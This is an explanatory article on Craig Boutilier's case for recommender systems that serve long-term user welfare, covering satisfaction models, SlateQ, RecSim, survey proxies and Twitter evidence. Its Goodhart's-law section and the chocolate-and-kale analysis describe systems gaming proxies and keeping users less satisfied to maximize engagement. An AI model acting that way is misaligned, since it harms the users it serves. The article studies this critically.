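# Craig Boutilier on long-term user welfare and engagement in recommender systems

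## What Boutilier argues, and what engagement leaves out

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, often without a search query. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, continue playlists, pick news stories and suggest purchases. Most of them rank items by how a model predicts the user will immediately respond. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at Google, argues that they should serve the long-term interests of their users and of everyone else they affect. He has made this argument mostly with co-authors, and it is based on the difference between what people do on a platform and what they get out of it.

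### How a recommender system picks items

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderators and automatic filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in particular ways, such as clicking or sharing. The system combines these predictions into one score per item, typically a weighted sum, and mixes in other signals such as the credibility of the source. The highest-scoring items become the user's list. Many systems then compare the items with one another to avoid filling the list with near-copies.

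The weights can determine which item ranks higher. In an invented example, a service gives a click a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 20. A celebrity clip with a 30% chance of a click and a 0.5% chance of a share scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. A long explainer with a 15% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a share scores 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, and ranks higher. If the service cuts the weight on a share to 5, the clip ranks higher, by 0.325 to 0.25. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the order changes only because someone at the company has decided that a share is worth less.

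### Engagement and what it stands in for

Engineers call this kind of ranking "optimizing for engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behavior that arises in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or some other party. The value may therefore not be the user's, and people may be wrong about the link between behavior and value for a particular person or video. The definition excludes survey answers, because filling in surveys isn't part of ordinary use.

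Satisfaction is how content a user is with the system. Someone who leaves a playlist running all afternoon produces hours of engagement, whether they loved it or were in another room. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) uses the playlist as its example of satisfaction that a recommender system generally cannot observe.

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person, judged by that person's own preferences. Their example is a camera. The system records a sale, and the buyer may be content with the recommendation that day, but the camera's utility depends on whether it can take the pictures the buyer wanted, such as action shots of children playing sports. The recommendation concerned zoom and price, which are means to the photographs the buyer cared about.

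User welfare is wider again: how well a user's life or interests go over time. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks spent more time with others offline and reported better subjective well-being. Engagement statistics would have recorded the same four weeks as a loss. (The wider evidence on social media and well-being conflicts, as they also say, and most studies cannot separate the effect of the recommendations from that of everything else on the platform. The experiment illustrates the difference between engagement and welfare. It doesn't show that recommender systems make people unhappy.)

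Boutilier's models usually represent welfare as long-term utility. This makes the mathematics possible, but utility is an imperfect measure of welfare because someone who is misinformed, addicted or resigned to very little can get what they prefer and still do badly.

### The argument

Boutilier came to recommender systems from the study of preferences. Before joining Google in 2015, he was a professor at the University of Toronto and co-founded Granata Decision Systems, according to his Google Research profile page, *Craig Boutilier*. His papers from those years, as listed on his own page, *Research Papers available online*, are largely about voting, matching and preference elicitation, which means finding out what people want by asking them well-chosen questions. In that field, a person's utility is unknown to the system, which has to estimate it before acting. Answering questions takes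 effort, so a camera shop's software should ask about zoom only if the expected improvement in its recommendation, known as the expected value of information, is large enough to justify the customer's effort. To a researcher with this training, a click is also uncertain evidence about utility.

Boutilier and his co-authors don't number their premises, but the case comes down to something like this:

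1. Most recommender systems are myopic and treat users one at a time.
2. A user's utility comes from a long sequence of items and its later effects.
3. Behavior is imperfect evidence of utility.
4. **So:** recommender systems should model their users and optimize over long horizons.

Myopic recommendation means choosing items by the immediate response expected and ignoring later effects. Boutilier and colleagues say that "most practical recommenders of any import" do this, but cite no survey. All three authors work at Google, so they are in a position to know about at least some of those systems. Stray and colleagues, a group that includes people from Meta, Spotify and the BBC, make the same claim about the majority of deployed systems. This lends some support, though Boutilier co-wrote both papers. Neither group denies that recommender systems make sophisticated use of the past, but a system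 can draw on years of history and still choose only for the next click. YouTube, for instance, has deployed a neural network that reads a user's history as a sequence. The criticism that recommenders treat users one at a time is separate and concerns side effects. If no users are sent to a small creator this month, the creator may quit, and next year's users lose out.

The best test of the premise about sequences is a problem that Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz point out in their own starting model. The model represents each user *u* and each item *c* as a list of numbers and takes the product *u·c* as the user's affinity for the item, which for now counts as utility. It also assumes that the system knows everyone's tastes perfectly. The best policy is then to answer every request with the item for which *u·c* is largest. But playing a song doesn't alter *u*, so the system picks the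 same song every time. They joke in a footnote that a music service would do best by playing the user's favorite song on repeat forever.

The joke rules out any theory on which a listener's utility is the sum of fixed scores for individual songs, but it doesn't rule out myopic recommendation. A myopic service could avoid ever getting stuck by lowering a song's score for a while after each play and choosing the best next song given what the listener has just heard.

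Planning ahead improves recommendations only if the current choice changes the value of later ones. Let *r(c, h)* be the immediate value of item *c* to a user with history *h*, and let *V(h, c)* be the best total value achievable after that user consumes *c*. A myopic recommender picks the item with the largest *r(c, h)*, while one that plans ahead picks the item with the largest *r(c, h) + V(h, c)*. Their choices differ only when *V(h, c)* varies enough between items to change which item ranks first.

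Boutilier and his co-authors mention cases where it does, such as educational material and music sessions meant to broaden someone's taste, where the early items may be less fun than the familiar alternative. They also suggest that the utility of watching videos may not add up evenly. Value may build slowly at first, because a large amount of weak content can feel like a waste of time, and beyond some point the viewer has had enough. The paper offers these as guesses, and they are plausible. For an app that someone opens to check the weather, *V* is presumably flat and myopia does no harm. The size of the delayed effects on a real platform is an empirical question, and the models of hidden user satisfaction are an attempt to estimate it.

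The evidence problem has several sources. People tend to click what sits at the top of the list, and their choices shift with the way a platform frames the options. They also tend to pick what is already popular, and an item may be popular partly because the system kept recommending it. Random errors average out over billions of clicks, but position bias doesn't, because it pushes nearly everyone in the same direction. Engineers can estimate position bias and correct for it. It is harder to account for outcomes the system never observes, such as what happens when the camera is used, or whether a diner could park near an otherwise suitable restaurant.

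The conclusion may not follow, because it combines the horizon (how far ahead a recommender system optimizes) with the target (what it optimizes for). This distinction already appears in the literature.

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximize total reward over a sequence of steps, so it can account for long-term effects, but it doesn't determine what the reward should be. Stray and colleagues observe that platforms have so far used it largely to optimize long-term engagement. That may still be better than optimizing short-term engagement, since people who are unhappy with a service often leave. But they may also stay out of habit. In another study that Stray and colleagues cite, people who took a break from social media, or could set limits on their future screen time, used it less afterwards, which suggests a problem of self-control. A system that maximizes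 watch time over six months therefore meets Boutilier's demand for a long horizon, but not his demand that the system optimize for user welfare.

Boutilier treats engagement as an incomplete signal but does not propose discarding it, and the 2023 paper explains why recommender systems will continue to depend on it. Nobody can state preferences over millions of items, people often misjudge their preferences even in simple settings, and answering questions takes time and may feel intrusive. The authors therefore want to combine behavioral data with direct questions and better models of how people choose. Critics who want platforms to stop optimizing for engagement also have to say what platforms should optimize for instead, a question Stray and colleagues raise.

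### From the 2018 keynote to the ecosystem papers

The position took shape over several years, and not all of it is Boutilier's own. In *Toward User-Centric Recommender Systems*, the abstract of a solo keynote at the AAMAS conference in Stockholm, Boutilier (2018) grants that AI has improved some aspects of social welfare by widening access to information and products. But he complains that recommender systems have only a limited ability to personalize and to "engage users in meaningful ways", and that their effect on long-term behavior is poorly understood. His remedies include preference elicitation, behavioral economics, and reinforcement learning with models of latent state, meaning facts about a user that the system has to infer. The abstract contains much of the later argument, but it doesn't charge recommender systems with myopia, and it describes engaging users as something they do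 too little of.

His talks from the following year, all titled *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, are more technical. Boutilier's abstract for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML mentions "long-term cumulative effects" but is mostly about SlateQ, a method for applying reinforcement learning to whole lists of recommendations, and about an experiment with YouTube. His Zurich seminar (2019) adds a technique for learning from weak, noisy signals. In the abstract for his Fields Institute talk, he plans to close with a few remarks on user-centric systems, "time permitting".

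Boutilier went further in a talk at the Simons Institute, to judge by a viewer's notes, *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2019). The notes list acting in the user's best interests among the aims that drive his thinking. But in the formal problem they record for lists of recommendations, the reward is immediate engagement and the objective is to maximize cumulative engagement over a session. This is the clearest example of the difference between his stated aim and the quantity in his equations.

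The claim that users' interests are entangled came from Boutilier's work with co-authors. In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020), on which Boutilier is the last author, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues reject the usual assumption that a system can maximize one user's utility independently of everybody else's. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz built their 2023 paper around that idea. They draw on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people with private information, and call for an explicit social choice function, a rule for trading one person's interests against another's. In *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), a shorter version for the AAAI conference, they keep the argument and call for measures of outcomes "beyond one-shot engagement metrics". They also soften the wording slightly in the abstract, where modeling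 everyone's incentives goes from "strictly necessary" in 2023 to "needed".

The explicit link to AI alignment comes from a different and much larger group. Stray and colleagues describe alignment as the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, even though nobody can specify the correct action for every case. They treat it as one of several ways to discuss the values in a recommender system, alongside fairness, well-being and human rights. The 2022 version has 21 authors. Jonathan Stray of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is first and Boutilier is fifth, and the account of alignment cites work by another co-author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, so it would be a stretch to attribute that framing to Boutilier personally. The passage on reinforcement learning is closer to his own research and cites papers he co-wrote, but it has the same 21 authors. The 2023 ecosystem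 paper lists "human-value alignment" among the research areas that its challenges touch.

Boutilier's more recent work focuses more on conversation. On April 28, 2026, he gave a solo talk about using large language models to help people make decisions. The abstract, in Dalhousie University's *FCS Distinguished Lecture Series* (2026), covers preference elicitation, critiquing decisions and simulating users, but doesn't mention engagement or alignment. A system that can ask people what they want needs to guess less from their clicks, although according to the 2023 paper, their answers are subject to many of the same biases.

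## Modeling a user's hidden satisfaction over time

In the models that Boutilier has built with colleagues at Google, satisfaction is one of the main ways in which today's recommendation changes the value of later ones. Someone who has watched a lot of junk becomes a little less content with the service, and then engages less with whatever it offers next. (Boutilier is the last-named author on all the papers that set out these models. None of the models is his alone.)

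### Decision processes and Q-values

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice can affect what happens later. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For a recommender system, the state describes the user, an action is a recommendation, and the reward in most of this work is some measure of engagement.

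A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward, with discounting, from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards:

*Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)*

A recommender system that plans ahead tries to maximize the sum *r(c, h) + V(h, c)*, which is a Q-value. If the discount factor *γ* is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the system is myopic. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its size.

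In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the state is hidden, and the system receives only noisy observations, such as how long someone listened. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who turns off a song, perhaps because she disliked it or perhaps because someone rang her doorbell. Ideally, the system keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. Exact updating usually takes too much computation, so practical systems keep a rougher summary of the user's history.

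### Chocolate and kale

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, reduce a service's catalog to two kinds of item. "Chocolate", meaning manipulative, provocative or distracting content, is immediately appealing but gradually lowers satisfaction. "Kale" is less appealing but gradually raises it. Satisfaction is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and engagement varies randomly around *s* times the item's appeal. A more satisfied user therefore engages more with everything on average, but at any given level of *s*, chocolate gets more engagement than kale on average.

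An invented example, simpler than theirs, shows the conflict. A user starts at *s* = 0.5. A chocolate item produces 10*s* in engagement and changes *s* to 0.9*s*. A kale item produces 6*s* and changes *s* to *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). The table compares a service that recommends only chocolate with one that recommends only kale.

| Recommendation | Chocolate: *s* | Earns | Total | Kale: *s* | Earns | Total |
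|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 9.50 | 0.55 | 3.30 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 4.05 | 13.55 | 0.60 | 3.57 | 9.87 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 3.65 | 17.20 | 0.64 | 3.81 | 13.68 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.28 | 20.48 | 0.67 | 4.03 | 17.71 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2.95 | 23.43 | 0.70 | 4.23 | 21.94 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 2.66 | 26.09 | 0.73 | 4.41 | 26.35 |

At first, chocolate earns 5 and kale earns 3. Kale earns more per step from the fourth recommendation onward, and its running total is higher from the seventh. A myopic service still recommends chocolate every time, because 10*s* is larger than 6*s* at every step, even as the user becomes less satisfied.

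The model in the paper adds a running score *p* of past recommendations, which fades by a factor *β* at each step and then gains 1 for kale or loses 1 for chocolate. Satisfaction is an S-shaped function of that score, *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−τp)), where *τ* sets how strongly satisfaction responds. Mladenov and colleagues chose this shape partly because it resembles real data. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found that changing the number and quality of ads gradually shifted people's tendency to click over several months, and Wilhelm and colleagues found similarly slow changes in engagement when YouTube diversified its recommendations. Both studies observed behavior, and Mladenov and colleagues say it is a hypothesis that satisfaction lies behind these changes.

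Kale isn't always the right choice in this model. Above some level of satisfaction, chocolate has the higher Q-value, because the engagement it adds now outweighs the later engagement lost to lower satisfaction. The effect is large with the settings from the paper's first experiment (*β* = 0.9, *τ* = 0.25, and an appeal of 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale). By the paper's equations, a user who gets only kale settles at a satisfaction of about 0.92 and yields about 1.8 units of engagement per item. One chocolate after every two kale items lowers average satisfaction to about 0.70 but raises engagement to about 2.9 units per item. A system that plans perfectly would therefore keep this user less satisfied than it could, because its reward is engagement. Satisfaction is part of the model's state, and the system maintains it only as far as doing so increases engagement.

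### Why holding an action makes the difference learnable

Even a system with the right goal and horizon may fail to learn which item is better. One recommendation barely changes satisfaction, so its long-term effect is small relative to the total, and noise can hide it. Mladenov and colleagues use the term "advantage" for the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

The invented example gives a sense of scale. Take *γ* = 0.95, and suppose that the service will recommend only kale after its first choice. Starting with kale is then worth 99.3, and starting with one chocolate is worth 97.4. The gap is 1.9, or about 2%, and a learner whose estimates are off by three points in either direction can't reliably tell which choice is better. (If *γ* is below about 0.83, one chocolate first really is better, so the service also has to care enough about the future.)

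If the service must instead hold its first choice for five recommendations, kale is still worth 99.3, because the service would have kept serving kale anyway. Five chocolates followed by kale are worth only 89.0. The gap grows from 1.9 to 10.3, so an error of three points no longer hides it. The authors call this advantage amplification. It happens because the loss from a bad action accumulates over every step of the hold, while holding an action loses nothing when the best action would have stayed the same.

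On a real platform, the noise comes largely from the system's rough summary of the user. If *ε* measures how far that summary distorts predictions of the next state, the resulting error in a Q-value can be as large as *ε* times the maximum reward, divided by (1 − *γ*)². More data of the same kind doesn't remove this error, because it comes from what the summary leaves out. Moving from *γ* = 0.95 to *γ* = 0.99 multiplies the maximum error by 25, so the longer horizon that Boutilier wants also makes learning harder. He and his coauthors estimate that a policy can keep influencing a user's hidden state for 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

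Holding an action can reduce long-term value because the service can't react in the meantime. The paper's proofs limit this loss when the hidden state changes slowly. If an action's Q-value can change by at most *L* in one step, the best policy that holds every action for *k* steps loses at most 2*kL*/(1 − *γ*) compared with the best policy that can switch at any time. A second theorem shows that the enlarged gap is at least the original gap times (1 − *γ*^k)/(1 − *γ*), minus penalties that grow with *L*. For *k* = 5 and *γ* = 0.99, the multiplier is 4.9, but the penalties are so large that the guaranteed gap is bigger than the original only if the original is more than about 260 times *L*. This worst-case guarantee therefore covers only very slow change, though holding actions may well help where it doesn't apply.

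The paper also analyzes a more flexible method, which imposes an artificial penalty each time the system switches actions. The system then keeps to one action until the benefit of switching outweighs the penalty, but it can still respond to a sudden event. The paper's guarantees for this method cover problems with two actions.

In simulations, Boutilier and his colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the satisfaction level given to the learner. For each setting, they trained ten policies, each on 30,000 simulated recommendations, and measured the discounted engagement the policies produced. Holding each action for three or five steps increased this engagement by a factor of up to almost 2 at *γ* = 0.99. Switching costs helped less, and policies with too high a cost did worse than those with none. A second experiment, with items that ranged continuously from chocolate to kale, produced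 similar gains.

Some of the near doubling may have come from how the learners explored. They chose actions at random, and in the holding condition they held those random actions for several steps, which the authors suspect gave them more useful training data. All the users were simulated, so the experiments show that the method can work if satisfaction behaves roughly as the model assumes.

### SlateQ and the YouTube test

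Most services recommend a list, known as a slate, and this multiplies the number of possible actions. There are almost a billion ways to fill three ordered slots from 1,000 candidates, and no service could try them all. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, solve this with a method called SlateQ, which builds the value of a list *A* from the values of its items:

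*Q(s, A) = the sum, over items i on the list, of P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i)*

Here *P(i | s, A)* is the chance that a user in state *s* picks item *i* from the list, and *Q(s, i)* is the long-term value if the user does. Picking nothing counts as one of the options.

One of their small examples shows how this changes a ranking. The chance that a user picks an item is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. Item *a* has a weight of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8. Two *b* items each have a weight of 1 and a value of 1, and picking nothing has a weight of 1 and a value of 0. A list of *a* and one *b* has an expected long-term value of (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.65, while a list of the two *b* items has one of 2/3. The better list leaves out *a*, the item the user is most likely to click, because *a* would draw clicks away from items with more long-term value.

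The formula assumes that the user picks at most one item from each list, and that both the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked. The first assumption fits a video service, where someone who comes back for a second video gets a new list. The second is more doubtful because it implies that a page of lurid thumbnails has no effect on a user who scrolls past them all. Ie and colleagues concede that items people see but don't pick may matter in some settings. SlateQ also needs a model of how users choose, but most services already have one that predicts clicks.

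Planning ahead increased engagement modestly in simulation. The simulated users had limited time, which good items used up more slowly. Average engagement per session was 159.2 units with random lists, 166.3 with a myopic system, and 174.6 with the best version of SlateQ. A simpler version, which the team later used on YouTube, reached 168.4, about 1% more than the myopic system.

The live test ran on the YouTube homepage for three weeks and covered a small share of users. The control was YouTube's existing system, which its engineers had tuned heavily for immediate engagement. For the treatment group, the team kept the same neural network design and input features, but in the ranking score they replaced predicted immediate engagement with predicted engagement added up over a number of days that the paper doesn't specify. The test measured engagement time, which was higher in the treatment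 group's sessions. The gain was statistically significant and lasted through the test. The paper plots the size of the gain but doesn't state it in the text.

This result is evidence for optimizing over a long horizon, since the control was a strong commercial system and the change was narrow. But it doesn't show that doing so improves user welfare, because both the reward and the measure of success were long-term engagement. In a footnote, Ie and colleagues treat long-term engagement as reflecting "some form of user satisfaction", but they don't report any measure of satisfaction that could confirm this.

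The test didn't include a model of hidden satisfaction either. The team reused the existing system's features as the state, reasoning that they already summarized a user's history well, so any influence of satisfaction had to come through those features. The test also lasted only three weeks, while Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang saw people's responses to ads change over months. The result may have come from slow changes in satisfaction, or from choosing videos that led users to watch another video the same evening.

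### Simulated satisfaction

The team couldn't easily study these questions with old data, because they couldn't tell from a log of what users did under one policy what those users would have done under a very different one. So in 2019 Google released RecSim, an open-source platform for building simulated users. Each simulated user has some features that the recommender system can observe and others, such as satisfaction, that it can't. The user picks an item from a list, consumes it, and changes state according to a rule the researcher writes. For example, satisfaction might rise when an item is good and matches the user's interests. Researchers used RecSim for the chocolate and kale experiments and for the SlateQ simulations.

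RecSim is meant to isolate one feature of user behavior and find out which algorithms can handle it. Ie, Hsu and colleagues don't expect anyone to deploy policies learned in RecSim on a live service. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) write in their announcement of the platform that realism in every respect is not an explicit goal.

RecSim's successor, RecSim NG (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), can also estimate hidden features from behavior. In one demonstration, a user's satisfaction tends to rise if the best item on the new list suits them better than the best item on the previous list, and to fall if it suits them worse. Satisfaction adds to the appeal of every item, so a sufficiently unhappy user almost always picks nothing and has effectively left.

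The trend rule is a different theory of satisfaction from the chocolate and kale model, in which an endless supply of chocolate steadily lowers satisfaction. Under the trend rule, satisfaction has no tendency to fall if every list is equally bad. Neither paper fits its rule to people's reports of their own satisfaction, so there is little basis for choosing between the rules. The demonstration also leaves out the hardest step, inferring satisfaction. The program recovered each user's interests and sensitivity to changes in quality, but Mladenov and colleagues gave it the satisfaction levels as data.

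### PASTA and the present state of the work

More recent work fits its user models to data from people. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) presents PASTA, a system that helps a user create a picture they have in mind. The user types a short prompt. On each of five turns, a language model proposes 25 longer versions of the prompt, and the system uses a learned Q-value to choose four. It shows four images for each, and the user picks the set they prefer. As in SlateQ, the value of the four prompts together is computed from their individual values, here as a plain average.

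The hidden state is the user's type, one of a fixed number of taste profiles. The team combined more than 7,000 sessions completed by about 100 paid raters with public data on image preferences. They used this data to learn two models for each type, one of what such a user picks and one of how much utility the images provide. Accuracy stopped improving at around 16 types, where the model predicted raters' choices about 70% of the time. The team then generated over 30,000 more sessions with simulated users.

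On each turn, raters judged whether the images they had chosen were better than those from the turn before. PASTA did best against an untrained Gemini model when it was trained on both real and simulated sessions, but did slightly worse than the untrained model when trained on simulated sessions alone. Nabati and colleagues report an 85% relative improvement in a direct comparison of the final images. They acknowledge that they couldn't assign raters to the versions at random, so differences in timing and in who was available may have affected the turn-by-turn results.

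PASTA is closer than the YouTube test to what Boutilier says he wants in that its evaluation uses people's opinions of the result, not the minutes they spend. It is further away in that the hidden state no longer evolves. A user's type stays fixed for the whole session, and the horizon is five turns. The reward comes only at the last turn and is the learned model's estimate of the user's utility, even for sessions with human raters.

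The raters answered their questions as soon as they finished the session, and the study measured nothing after that, such as whether they had any use for the picture or still liked it a week later. For the camera buyer, the utility of a recommendation depended on this kind of later outcome.

Boutilier's Google Research page lists several 2026 papers that continue the work on user modeling. ConvApparel tests how closely simulated shoppers resemble real ones in conversation, and Controllable User Simulation examines how to steer simulated users without distorting their behavior. MaxIM trains a language model to keep a short running summary of a long history, a modern version of the belief-state problem. None of the three abstracts mentions satisfaction that builds up or wears away over months.

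## What can be measured, and how a proxy goes wrong

A recommender system that plans for satisfaction needs at least occasional evidence of whether its users are satisfied. Platforms get this evidence mainly from what users do, what they answer in surveys, and how paid raters or other annotators judge the content. Stray and colleagues point out that a measurement rarely captures everything people mean by a value. Most metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what matters.

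### Behavior, surveys and annotation

Behavioral data covers every user, costs little to collect, and is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than the alternatives, although collecting so much of it threatens users' privacy. But the same behavior can mean different things. If older people read more slowly, a service that treats reading time as satisfaction will overestimate how much they like everything. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared behavior with more than two million survey answers on a commercial platform. Users had typically got further through items they rated highly, so completion is some evidence of satisfaction, but people who had finished the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings.

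Companies can also survey users directly. Facebook has asked users whether posts were "worth their time", and YouTube asks them to rate earlier recommendations. But on the platform that Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, only about 2% of surveys are answered, and only one interaction in thousands has a rating. Asking more often would interrupt what people came to do. Most of the ratings are high, perhaps because people are more willing to answer about things they loved. Answers also depend on the wording of the question and people's wish to look good, and demographic groups can differ in how they respond.

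Annotation works best for properties of the item itself. Editors at Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. Hiring raters costs money, so their labels cover only part of a catalog. Raters are also inconsistent, and some of the work can harm their mental health.

Raters have much more trouble judging what a user felt. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot, then went back over the conversation and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn. Other people read the transcripts and guessed what the shoppers had reported. Kendall's τ between the guesses and the reports was about 0.155 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Ties aside, a τ of 0.155 means that a rater comparing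 two turns picks the one the shopper found more satisfying about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A language model did about as well as the human raters, and it agreed with them far more closely than either agreed with the shoppers (0.579 for satisfaction). Researchers commonly check annotations by seeing whether annotators agree, but here the annotators agreed fairly well even though their guesses about what the user felt were only slightly better than chance.

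### Predicting survey answers

Because so few people answer surveys, companies train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict how every user would rate every item. Stray and colleagues describe this as common in industry and see it as an emerging way to align recommender systems with human values. They warn that the predictions are "just proxies" and recommend continually comparing them with real answers. Errors can enter when a survey answer is used to measure satisfaction, and again when the model predicts that answer. The comparison catches only the second kind of error, because an accurate model will also reproduce answers that misreport satisfaction.

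Christakopoulou and colleagues put such predictions into the reward of a reinforcement-learning system. The reward was engagement multiplied by the predicted probability that the user would give an item four or five stars, or zero if that probability was below 0.75. The control was a similar system rewarded for engagement alone. Both systems supplied candidates to a separate ranking model and ran for over a month on randomly assigned users.

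Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23%, and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Users answered too rarely for this measurement, so the team used a second model to predict their answers. That model differed in design and inputs from the one used in the reward, but the two could still share errors. Users' own answers and actions are better evidence. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, and dismissals of recommended items fell by 3.03%, although the satisfaction model had never used dismissals. All of these changes are small improvements.

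### Means and ends

Even an honest survey answer may come too early to show whether a product met the customer's goal. Boutilier and colleagues borrow the decision theorist Ralph Keeney's distinction between means objectives and ends objectives. For the camera buyer, zoom and price were means, and good pictures were the end. A purchase is about as strong a behavioral signal as a shop can get, since the customer gives up money, but it shows only that the customer expected the camera to take good pictures. A five-star rating on the day of delivery shows little more, because the customer has hardly used the camera.

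They suggest that a system might do better to ask customers what pictures they want to take, especially if it can predict better than they can how technical features affect the result. That would improve the recommendation, but the shop still wouldn't learn how the pictures came out. In other cases, the goal is a change in the person. If someone follows the news to understand an issue, the outcome that matters is what they know afterwards, which clicks don't measure.

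### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Stray and colleagues give the example of test scores. When scores decide which students advance, instructors teach to the test, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of learning.

A related worry in AI alignment is proxy gaming, which means raising a proxy in ways that do not raise, or that lower, what it stands for. This can happen in a recommender system without any intention to cheat. Suppose that each of 100 videos has a 70% chance of satisfying a user, and that a model's estimates of this chance are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. The video with the highest estimate will score about 83% on average, but the user's chance of liking it is still 70%. The harder a system searches for high scores, the more it selects items the model has overestimated.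 A model can therefore be accurate on ordinary items and still be misleading on the ones the system selects.

### Whether a longer horizon solves the problem

In the chocolate and kale example, engagement depended on satisfaction, so a service that looked far enough ahead did better by keeping its user satisfied. Suppose instead that engagement depends on habit, *h*, which also starts at 0.5. Chocolate now produces engagement of 10*h* and raises *h* to *h* + 0.1(1 − *h*), while kale produces 6*h* and lowers *h* to 0.9*h*. Satisfaction, *s*, changes as before.

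| Recommendation | Chocolate: *h* | *s* | Total earned | Kale: *h* | *s* | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 16.45 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 8.13 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 43.91 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 15.65 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 156.08 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 26.35 |

Recommending only chocolate now maximizes engagement at every horizon, because chocolate produces more engagement immediately and leaves a stronger habit for every later item. Planning ahead increases its advantage. Starting with chocolate rather than kale is worth 2 units more to a myopic service, and about 8.6 units more to a service with a discount factor of 0.95 that will recommend chocolate from then on. Satisfaction meanwhile falls toward zero, but engagement data can't reveal the fall because satisfaction no longer affects engagement.

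The variant resembles a model from economics. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model users with inconsistent preferences, who consume some content on impulse and would choose differently on reflection. The platform wants to maximize its users' utility but can observe only their engagement. Users may spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. Engagement may also rise steadily until users abruptly quit, a possibility the habit variant leaves out. A platform that foresaw this would have a reason to limit engagement, but only enough to keep users from leaving.

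In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who are partly habitual and partly goal-directed. When the system maximized engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly developed addictive behavior, while those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left. The researchers built the addictive dynamics into the simulation, so the result is little evidence of how common such users are.

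Engagement and utility can diverge even without habit. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) analyzes a service that offers two items at a time, each either popular or niche. A niche item might be worth 99 to one user in 100 and −1 to everyone else, while a popular item is worth 1 to everybody. Every click counts equally toward engagement. If the users who would love a niche item are rare enough, the service maximizes engagement by offering only popular items, and those users never find it.

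Their alternative is to offer one item of each kind, and to switch to popular items alone if the user's choices suggest no special liking for the niche. Compared with offering only popular items, this costs a fully myopic service 10.6% of its engagement and raises average utility by 29.3%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost is 0.12% and the gain is 53.4%. A longer horizon thus makes serving users almost free, but a service that maximizes engagement still won't pay the small cost that remains. (The gain goes to the few enthusiasts. Everyone else does slightly worse while the service is learning their tastes.)

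### Evidence from Twitter and ChatGPT

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's engagement-based ranking against what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

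Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24). Participants wanted the engagement-based feed's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the company's engagement data did not show that users wanted the political tweets less.

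The researchers also re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by their answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. The pool was tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

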